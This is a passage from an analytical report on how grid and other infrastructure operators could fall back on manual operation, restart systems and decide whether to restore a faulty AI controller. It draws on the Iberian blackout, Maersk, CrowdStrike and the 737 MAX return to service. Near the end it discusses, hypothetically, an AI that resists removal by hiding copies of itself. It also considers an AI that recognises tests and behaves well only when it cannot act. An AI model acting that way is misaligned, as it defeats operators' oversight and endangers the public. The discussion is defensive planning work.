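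Cost is a much weaker objection to training people who already have other jobs. FERC's participants would call on staff who normally maintain or build lines. Training 336 of these people for two days a year costs roughly $470,000 in wages. Radios, generators and paper drawings add another $1 million, bringing the total to about $1.5 million a year. That is worth spending if the operator needs manual operation more than once in 40 years.

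This calculation assumes that the 336 people are already employed, but automation saves money partly by cutting such jobs. If AI and remote control would let the operator cut 100 field jobs, keeping those people costs $15 million a year. To cover that cost, they would have to save the operator $60 million once every four years, which few operators would expect. But the same crews also repair storm damage, so the risk of losing the AI doesn't have to justify the whole cost.

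Operators could share crews with their neighbours, as they do after storms. But if the neighbours use the same AI and have to switch it off on the same day, they will have nobody to lend. An operator might instead pay for a second control centre. That would be useful more often, but it would not help with a fault in software that both centres run.

Whether the crews are worth their cost also depends on whose losses count. A blackout that costs the operator $60 million might cost its customers billions. For the dependent operator in the earlier cost model, stopping the AI caused $12 billion in lost service, compared with $0.2 billion with a good fallback. That difference justifies spending $15 million a year on crews even if they are needed only once in 500 years. An operator that pays for the crews but doesn't bear its customers' losses will probably keep too few of them unless a regulator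 requires more.

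## Restarting the service from systems that can be trusted

Crews working by hand can keep part of a service going, but they tire and their fuel runs out, so the operator eventually has to restore the normal equipment and its control computers. If a power grid has gone completely dark, engineers also have to restart it. This is a separate job from rebuilding the computers, and each can delay the other.

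### How a black start works

A black start is the restart of a power grid from total shutdown, using plants that need no outside electricity. Most large plants can't do this, because their pumps, fans and controls need power before the plant can produce any. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, quotes an engineer who says that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it. The work usually goes like this:

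1. Staff open breakers across the dead grid, so that returning power reaches only the lines they choose.
2. A plant that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric plant or a diesel generator, begins to run.
3. Staff connect a chain of lines and substations, called a cranking path, from that plant to a larger one, which can then start its pumps and fans.
4. They connect customers in small blocks, because a generator needs some demand to run steadily but a large block would slow it down too much.
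5. Several of these small grids, or islands, grow in different places. To join two of them, staff match their voltage, frequency and timing before closing the breaker between them.
6. Staff add plants and customers until the islands cover the whole grid.

The formula used earlier to set limits on an AI shows why the blocks must be small. If an island has one running plant rated at 100 MW, with an inertia constant of 3 seconds, connecting 10 MW of customers at once lowers the frequency at an initial rate of (10 × 50) / (2 × 3 × 100), or about 0.83 Hz per second. On the full 20 GW grid, the same 10 MW would lower it by about 0.004 Hz per second. A mistake that would go unnoticed on the full grid can therefore shut down an island. The 200 MW cap suggested earlier for an AI is twice this island's capacity, so limits designed for the full grid don't protect an island that is restarting.

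### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. AI did not cause the blackout. The final report of a 49-member expert panel, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes it to many interacting factors. The chart of causes in the panel's slides for the press, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), does not include AI.

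The blackout in Spain was caused by high voltage, not a shortage of power. Some grid equipment keeps voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which does no useful work. When protective devices disconnected generators because of the high voltage, those generators stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage rose further, and more generators disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the loss at more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

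Spain had devices called shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was already in use when the voltage began to climb, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends automatic switching. The grid needed more automation here, though a fixed rule that responds to a voltage reading might be enough.

Most of the restoration times below come from a preliminary account by ENTSO-E (2025). The last is from Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator.

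| Time after the collapse | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | A line from France brings power back into Spain |
| 31 minutes | The link from Morocco is live again |
| By about 1 hour | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 3 hours 38 minutes | The first of Portugal's two black-start plants succeeds, after failed attempts |
| 4 hours 53 minutes | The second succeeds |
| 6 hours 3 minutes | A line from Spain brings power to Portugal |
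| 11 hours 49 minutes | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 15½ hours | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| About 18½ hours | 99.95% of Spanish demand has power |

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains how the two countries restarted their grids differently. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts afterwards. Portugal had to begin with two of its own plants because its only neighbour, Spain, had also lost power. Portugal still finished first, probably because its grid is much smaller.

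During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, many people waited most of the day for power. It took until 10 pm to reconnect almost half of the supply area, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. At least seven people died from indirect consequences, three of them from carbon monoxide from emergency generators.

Black starts failed in at least six parts of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. The national grid companies' telephones worked, but some local distribution companies and power plants lost theirs. Staff also struggled to keep electrical islands stable because they couldn't control some renewable generation, and they had limited information about what small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, were doing. The panel's voluntary recommendations include realistic black-start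 tests every three years and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks.

Despite these problems, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that the recovery was considered a masterstroke for an outage of this size. It also helped that nobody was attacking the grid and that France and Morocco had power to send. If a fault in an AI model blacked out one country, and its neighbours used the same model, they might have no power to spare. Recovery would then probably take longer than sixteen hours.

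### A dark grid without its control computers

FERC's study with NERC also found that the participants' black-start plants, and the plants next in line, can start without the control computers, and that staff can join islands without them. In each island, one generator's controls hold the frequency steady. If an attacker had corrupted those controls, staff would switch to another generator's controls or build up a different island.

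Staff can work without live computer studies in the early stages because engineers have already simulated each step of the main route and, where feasible, of the alternatives. This is harder in later stages because connecting customers requires many people to coordinate by voice. The control room also needs readings from the lines to neighbouring grids to return to automatic balancing. Some participants have a small backup program that receives these readings through a separate channel.

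The failed black starts in Spain and Portugal are another reason to treat these plans as optimistic. The findings also depend on the equipment having simple local controls. An operator that let an AI choose the cranking path, or relied on one to steady an island with thousands of batteries, couldn't assume that a restart would work without the AI.

### Restarting while an attacker is still present

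DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran seven exercises up to October 2020 under its RADICS programme. Most took place on Plum Island, off Long Island, where researchers built a small working grid and had a team attack it.

In the scenario for the November 2018 exercise, the power had been off for a month and the backup batteries were empty. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) describes how more than 100 people spent seven days trying to restart two small utilities and supply one vital building. Sobczak reports that one utility started in manual mode because its staff couldn't trust the computers. By the sixth day both utilities were supplying the building, but then an attack shut one down. Staff had restored power to the building by the end of the seventh day.

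That success is weak evidence of the odds in a real attack, because the organisers made the attacks harder whenever the defenders were doing well, and so more or less arranged a narrow win. The delays are more informative. Researchers spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary oddity in the grid. When a tool needed its makers' help, the makers took an hour or two to arrive by ferry. The programme's manager, Walter Weiss, expected waits of days or more in a real emergency because there are so few specialists.

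Weiss said that a cyberattack can "make the grid not tell you the truth". A display might show, for example, that a dead substation has power, so nobody goes to restore it. Some of the tools therefore measured the electricity directly instead of relying on the grid's digital signals. That approach should work just as well when an AI, or a fault in one, has corrupted the display.

By the last exercise, utility staff and National Guard members could run the tools themselves, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). Tim Yardley, who led the building of the test grid, had earlier found that some tools relied on assumptions unlikely to hold in a real restoration (University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*). At the end, grid devices still had no built-in way to extract evidence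 of what an intruder had done to them, so it was hard to know which ones were clean.

T&D World's *Situational awareness for black start recovery* points out that nobody has yet had to restart several utilities together after a real cyberattack. The attackers in the RADICS exercises were also human, so the exercises didn't test a restart against an AI, which might act faster and in more places at once.

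### Rebuilding the computers

Power can return long before the control computers do, as it did in Ukraine in 2015. Rebuilding them takes four steps:

1. **Find a trusted copy.** This means software, settings or data that staff know to predate the fault and to be unaltered since.
2. **Install it on clean equipment.** Staff use new or fully erased machines and keep them apart from the old network.
3. **Restore in order of dependence.** Network equipment, clocks and the servers that check passwords come first, then databases and controllers, and finally displays and reports.
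4. **Check each part before reconnecting it.** Staff can compare its settings with engineering drawings, feed it recorded readings, and then connect it to one substation and watch the meters.

NIST, the US standards institute, is drafting a guide to this kind of work, SP 1800-41. Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) released the first public draft in May 2026, after working through attack scenarios with 11 companies. The guide covers cyberattacks on factories, so a grid operator recovering from an AI fault would have to adapt it.

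An older copy is more likely to be clean but leaves more work to redo. Suppose staff know that the fault began at some point in the last 60 days, with every day equally likely, and that they normally make 20 legitimate changes a day. A copy from 30 days ago has a 50% chance of predating the fault, and staff would have to re-enter 600 changes. A copy from 54 days ago has a 90% chance, but they would have to re-enter 1,080. At ten minutes per change, the work would take 100 hours with the newer copy and 180 hours with the older one.

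A fault can begin long before the first alarm. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI began stopping its tests after an alert on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first sign of trouble. Anyone who knew only about the alert would have thought a copy made on 10 July was safe.

Saving copies regularly gives staff more dates to restore from. In an opinion article for Power Magazine, Leo Simonovich, an executive at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, recommends routinely recording known-safe states of the system. His company sells security services to operators, but the precaution is useful whichever company supplies it.

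### Maersk's missing copy

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Meanwhile, the company handled much of its shipping manually.

Maersk almost lacked a trusted copy of its user accounts and permissions, which it had to restore before other software could safely return. According to *Wired*'s 2018 reconstruction, about 150 servers held this data. Each copied its data to the others, which protected the company if one failed, but the malware wiped nearly all of them. A server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, and staff carried its data to Britain by plane.

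Copies that update one another would also spread an AI's bad settings, so an operator needs at least one copy that stays disconnected. NotPetya is a weaker comparison when it comes to finding the damage. It made machines unusable, so staff knew which ones to rebuild, while an AI's wrong settings might be on machines that seem to work.

### CrowdStrike's 8.5 million machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Many kept crashing at startup before they could download the fix. Someone had to start each of these in a repair mode and delete the faulty file, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key.

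CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows installations were working again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how much of the repair was done. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, said its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each reset took 15 minutes, the work would take 10,000 hours, or 20 hours for 500 people working without a break.

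This was an ordinary software error, but an AI supplier's update could fail in a similar way at many operators on the same night. If the AI ran on the supplier's own servers, one team could undo the change, but if it ran on controllers in hundreds of substations, somebody might have to visit each one. An operator can reduce the risk by updating a few sites first and never updating the AI and its fallback at the same time.

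### Rogers and the tools that failed with the network

The Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its mobile and internet network on 8 July 2022, leaving more than 12 million customers without service for about 26 hours. Debit-card payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. The outage began when staff removed a filter from a router during an upgrade, and the resulting flood of routing data overwhelmed the core of the network.

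Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that the engineers' remote access to the equipment ran through the same core. When the core failed, they couldn't reach the routers or read the error logs. Many staff also relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, more than half of the outage.

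No AI was involved, but an operator that uses an AI to diagnose faults could become dependent on it in the same way. After switching off the AI, staff might find that they have no other tool for searching the logs. An operator that isolates its vital systems also needs to keep its repair tools and telephones in the isolated section with the equipment.

The review also found that Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high-risk, but a program changed the rating to low after earlier stages went well. Staff who are reconnecting rebuilt systems could make the same mistake. Even if ten substations reconnect without trouble, the eleventh may not be safe, especially if staff began with the simplest ones.

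### When the AI wrote the settings

After an attack, there is usually a date before which the system was clean. If an AI has been adjusting a grid's settings for 18 months, there may be no such useful date, even though nobody hacked the system. The last copy from before the AI's changes is 18 months old, and the operator has since added lines, plants and customers.

For example, last night's backup of the delivery agent's customer list is complete and unaltered, but it still omits the 50 remote households that the agent dropped. To find them, staff need a record that the agent didn't write, such as old invoices or the drivers' route sheets.

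Settings can be wrong for years without anyone noticing, even when people are responsible for them. The panel on the Iberian blackout found that many protection settings at Spanish generators did not match the requirements, and that some plants appeared to have kept the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support. An AI that changed such settings every week would make it even harder to keep a reliable inventory.

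The operator can prepare by recording every change the AI makes, along with the old value, in a log the AI can't alter. Suppose a grid has 2,000 settings and the AI has changed 600 of them. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each setting, checking those 600 would take 150 hours, or nearly four working days for five engineers. Without the log, they would have to check all 2,000, which would take more than 12 working days.

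Reversing the 600 changes would be quicker but could be dangerous. An engineer may have raised the limit on one line because the AI had lowered the limit on the next, and undoing only the AI's change would produce a combination that nobody has tested. Knight Capital made its losses worse in a similar way. Staff should therefore simulate the whole set of settings before using it.

The AI's records need checking too. If an agent marked a breaker as inspected, a crew may have to check it in person before relying on it during a restart.

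### A model the operator doesn't hold

An operator can keep a copy of its own software, but a supplier may hold the AI model's weights. The operator would then have to ask the supplier to restore an earlier version, and the supplier may have retired that version or be under a government order restricting it, as Anthropic was in June 2026. A contract could require the supplier to keep an old version available for a fixed period, but the operator would still need a fallback while it waited for the supplier to restore that version.

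Even if the operator holds the model's weights, restoring a trusted copy gives less assurance than it does for ordinary software. A digital fingerprint can show that the file is the one the operator installed, but the fault may have been in that file from the beginning. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and any notes it has saved, so staff who restore a clean model with its old notes could restore the fault as well.

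None of this needs to delay restoring the electricity. Staff can restart the service with the simple controllers and leave the AI off, if the rest of the system can start without it. The operator should test this in advance by starting the control system on spare equipment with no AI connected.

### If the AI might come back

No AI is known to have returned to a grid or water system after staff removed it, so an AI that resists removal is still a hypothetical case for infrastructure. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher considers the case in general terms. He allows an AI to survive in a contained state during the emergency, but wants people to remove its ability to operate freely before recovery begins. After an accident, this may only require disabling whatever made the systems act together, but an AI that resists might have hidden copies of itself, as in his home-device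 example.

If a copy of the AI survives on a connected system, staff could rebuild a control room perfectly and lose control of it again by reconnecting one cable. The sensible precautions are the same as those against human intruders. Staff replace every password before reconnecting, restore one connection at a time, and watch each for a while before adding the next. They keep the fallback ready throughout. These steps limit how much a surviving copy could reach before staff noticed it, but they can't prove that no copy survives.

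In the earlier cost model, with a service worth $1 billion a day, each extra day of checking costs an operator with a good fallback $0.1 billion and a dependent operator $0.6 billion. The dependent operator is therefore under much more pressure to reconnect early. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery should be judged by whether it preserves people's ability to choose what happens next, as well as by its speed. For an operator, that could mean accepting a slower restart that leaves it able to run the service without the AI.

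### How long the cases took

The times below measure different things, such as how long it took to reconnect substations or reinstall computers, so they are more useful for comparing causes of delay than for ranking the recoveries.

| Case | What failed | Partial service | Full service | What decided the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | The whole mainland grid | Areas in ten regions within about 4½ hours | About 15½ hours for the transmission grid | Power from France and Morocco helped; failed black starts and telephones slowed the work |
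| Portugal, 2025 | The whole mainland grid | First successful black start after 3 hours 38 minutes | 11 hours 49 minutes for the transmission grid | Two black-start plants that needed several attempts, then power from Spain |
| RADICS exercise, 2018 | A small test grid, under continuing attack | Both utilities supplying the vital building by day six | Not reached; one utility was down at the end | Continuing attacks, and a day lost to a false alarm |
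| Maersk, 2017 | 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | Some bookings and port work within days | Ten days for the main reinstallation, longer for some systems | One surviving copy of the account data |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows machines | 97% of installations within six days | About 99% within ten days | The number of people available to repair machines by hand |
| Rogers, 2022 | A national mobile and internet network | The same evening for some customers | About 26 hours for most customers | Repair tools and staff phones that used the failed network |

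## Deciding whether to give the AI control again

Once the service runs on systems that staff trust, the operator has to decide whether to leave the AI out for good, bring it back as an adviser, give it narrower authority than before, or replace it. By then the operator knows what it takes to run the service without the AI, which it probably didn't know before the fault.

In the gas-plant case, leaving the AI out makes sense if the fuel bill has hardly changed without it. On the earlier figures, an AI controlling 1 GW of plants saves $1,500 an hour, or about $13 million a year, so one $1 billion blackout would cost as much as the AI saves in 76 years. Leaving the AI out is harder where nothing else can do its work, as with 10,000 home batteries that have no fixed rule to follow.

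If the agent returns as an adviser, it can affect the plants only through a person. This arrangement may not last, because carrying out the advice takes work, as it did at Google's data centres.

Giving the AI narrower authority keeps some of the savings, but it helps only if the new limits address the fault. The delivery agent, for example, caused harm without exceeding any of its limits.

Replacing the AI is most attractive when nobody can explain what went wrong. But a new system has no operating record, and if it uses the same underlying model, it may have the same flaw. A conventional program with rules that engineers can read might do most of the job instead.

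Staff who have worked 84-hour weeks running substations by telephone will want full automation back, and so will the managers paying them. The best way to relieve them is to restore the ordinary automation first, because that removes most of the burden of manual operation and means that restoring the AI's control can wait.

### Six stages

There doesn't seem to be a standard procedure for giving an AI control of infrastructure again. The stages below apply ordinary testing practice to the gas-plant agent.

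| Stage | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the cause | Engineers can make the old version repeat the fault | New evidence contradicts the explanation: reopen the investigation |
| 2. Test the fix on the recorded incident | The new version handles that afternoon and many variations on it | It repeats the fault: stage 1 |
| 3. Run in parallel, with no effect on the plants | Its settings stay safe in hot weather as well as mild | It proposes an unsafe setting that nobody can explain: stage 1 |
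| 4. Advice only | Staff catch the deliberately bad proposals among the real ones | Staff approve faster than they can check: stage 3 |
| 5. Limited control | The stop order and the fallback work in every test | It breaks a limit or a stop order fails: switch off, stage 1 |
| 6. Wider control | Each increase in authority gets its own review | The model changes: stage 2. Conditions leave the tested range: stage 5 |

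Engineers have to explain both the low setting and why the backup copy kept sending it. The old version should fail when they replay the recorded afternoon. If it doesn't, the recording is probably missing whatever caused the fault, and a pass by the new version means little. A language-model agent may fail only some of the time. If the old agent makes the mistake in one replay out of ten, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing five replays without making it, so five clean replays of the new agent are weak evidence of a repair.

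Parallel running also can't show how the grid would respond to the agent's own settings, because the live measurements the agent reads result from another controller's decisions. Faults caused by automated systems reacting to one another may therefore appear only at stage 5, which is a good reason to keep the first cap low.

Control-room staff should be able to move the agent back a stage without asking anyone. The operator should also write the conditions for returning control before it needs them, because people who are tired and facing a large overtime bill are likely to choose easier ones.

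### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Time without failure, for one system | The agent might still fail as often as |
|---|---|
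| 1 month (720 hours) | Once in 240 hours |
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | Once in 2,920 hours |
| 3.4 years (30,000 hours) | Once in 10,000 hours |

After a month without a failure, the operator still can't rule out an average of one failure every ten days. Ten sites running the same agent could collect 30,000 hours in about four months, but those hours count in full only if the sites' conditions differ, since a heatwave that covers all ten is closer to one test than to ten.

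The bound assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. If the agent fails and engineers repair it, the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Similarly, a winter without failures is no evidence of how the agent will perform on hot afternoons. If a grid has ten very hot afternoons a year and the agent gets through all of them, it could still fail on about one in four such afternoons.

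Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. By their formula, a system that has run for 30,000 hours without failing would still have a one-in-four chance of failing in the next 10,000.

Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the common ones show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold during testing, while total running time grew nearly 12-fold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

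Testing alone would take too long to show that software meets the strictest safety targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. They calculated that testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and that testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

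These results are about systems that make many decisions a second. According to Butler and Finelli, the test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years if the system makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second. An agent that places one order a day is therefore much easier to test than one that balances a grid, although a language model usually needs more than a tenth of a second to answer. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

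Faster computers have made long simulated tests easier to run since the 1990s. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this but say the test itself is then open to doubt. For instance, the program that marks each answer right or wrong may not be trustworthy. They also say they never set a single numerical limit for all software, because what an operator can show depends on the system and the evidence.

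### Matching authority to evidence

How many clean hours are enough depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose the operator wants the agent's savings to cover its failures even if it fails as often as the upper bound allows. It then needs

n = 3 × (cost of one failure) / (savings per hour)

With a 200 MW cap, the AI saves $300 an hour. If the reserves cover its mistakes and each one costs $10,000, the operator needs 100 hours without a mistake. With control of 1 GW, the AI saves $1,500 an hour, but if a mistake could cause a $1 billion blackout, the operator needs two million hours, or 228 years. These costs are invented, and using the upper bound is cautious, but the second requirement is so long that no trial can justify the wider authority by itself. The operator would need some other protection, such as a tested simple controller that takes over before a mistake becomes a blackout.

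Littlewood and Strigini also recommend designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. They cite British guidance for nuclear plants that barred safety analysts from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. In their 2011 article, they add that society could accept looser requirements early in a system's life, as long as it openly treats this as a decision about acceptable risk.

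### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation regulators have published an unusually full account of returning an automatic system to service after it killed people. The system, MCAS, was software that followed fixed rules, not AI. It moved a surface on the aircraft's tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX triggered MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, which pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected the aircraft's trim and released the switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. All 189 people on board died. The aircraft type had been in service for 17 months, which had seemed to be good evidence that it was safe.

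The FAA (2020) responded within nine days by requiring pilots to use a revised procedure and telling Boeing to address the software, while the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA then required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carried out a procedure. Leaving a faulty AI in control and telling staff to watch for the fault would be much like the FAA's first response.

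The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 20 months later. MCAS came back with narrower authority:

- It compares two sensors instead of trusting one, and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep.
- It must stop while the pilots still have enough control to overcome it.
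- A separate monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts down wrong commands.

Boeing also separated some wiring, repaired a warning message and rewrote procedures. Airlines had to test the sensors on each aircraft, and pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA stopped allowing flights when certain related equipment was broken, including a light that warns of trim failures. An operator could similarly keep its AI switched off whenever the independent monitor is broken.

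More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review. They spent over 60,000 hours on it, or about 35 years of one person's work at 1,700 hours a year, not counting Boeing's work. A separate board checked Boeing's changes. According to FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), its members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA itself, and none had worked on the original approval.

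The approval covered only the version the experts had tested. An FAA board evaluated an early version of the new software and decided that pilots needed only ground training. Boeing then changed the software several times, so the FAA repeated the evaluation with Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators. This time they required simulator training.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, did its own review and cleared the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA. According to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), EASA began by asking why the aircraft needed MCAS at all. Its flight tests showed that the aircraft remained stable without MCAS but wouldn't fully meet the handling rules. An operator should likewise ask why it needs its AI at all, and there may be no rule that requires the AI's return.

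### What critics said

Investigations faulted Boeing and US regulators for missing fatal flaws, and pointed to lax government oversight (Laris, Aratani and Duncan (2020), in *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes*). EASA found weaknesses in how Boeing assessed safety and tested its assumptions about pilots' reactions, and concluded that the problems with MCAS "were not an isolated case". EASA let the aircraft return to service but banned it from a type of approach that needs very precise navigation, and got Boeing to agree to make further improvements later.

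The two regulators also disagreed about a false stall warning that shakes the pilot's controls. EASA let pilots silence it by pulling an electrical circuit breaker. The FAA refused, because in its tests pilots had to loosen their harnesses to reach the breaker, and pulling the wrong one created new hazards. Even after 20 months of work on the same aircraft, experts could reasonably differ about which remedy was safer.

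A lot of money was at stake because Boeing had 450 finished aircraft it couldn't deliver (Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020)). EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said his agency had worked without economic or political pressure (AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021)). The FAA and EASA had both approved the original aircraft, so their reports aren't neutral, but the length of the grounding suggests they didn't simply give in to the pressure.

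### Where a learning system differs

The regulators could wait partly because airlines had other aircraft. A grid has to keep running during the investigation, so a 20-month review is realistic only if operators can run the grid well without the AI.

MCAS was also much easier to explain and repair than a learned model would be. Engineers could read its rules, trace the fault to one sensor and change the part responsible. Retraining a learned model to handle hot afternoons may change how it behaves on cold mornings. Engineers cannot check for this by reading code, so they would have to repeat all the earlier tests as well as the one for the fault.

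If the model keeps learning after it regains control, the 3/n rule no longer applies, because each clean hour comes from a slightly different system. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate needs even more testing than a constant one. The operator can avoid this problem by freezing the model and treating every supplier update as a new version, though a frozen model may become less suited to the grid as the grid changes.

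The outside limits on MCAS carry over best, because they work without anyone understanding how a learned model reaches its decisions.

MCAS couldn't tell a test flight from a passenger flight, either, but an AI that works against its overseers might recognise a test. It has the most reason to behave well at stages 3 and 4, when it can't operate any equipment, so a clean record there wouldn't show how it would behave at stage 5. If the investigation finds signs that the AI was working against its overseers, the operator should not reinstate it, however many hours it has run without a fault.
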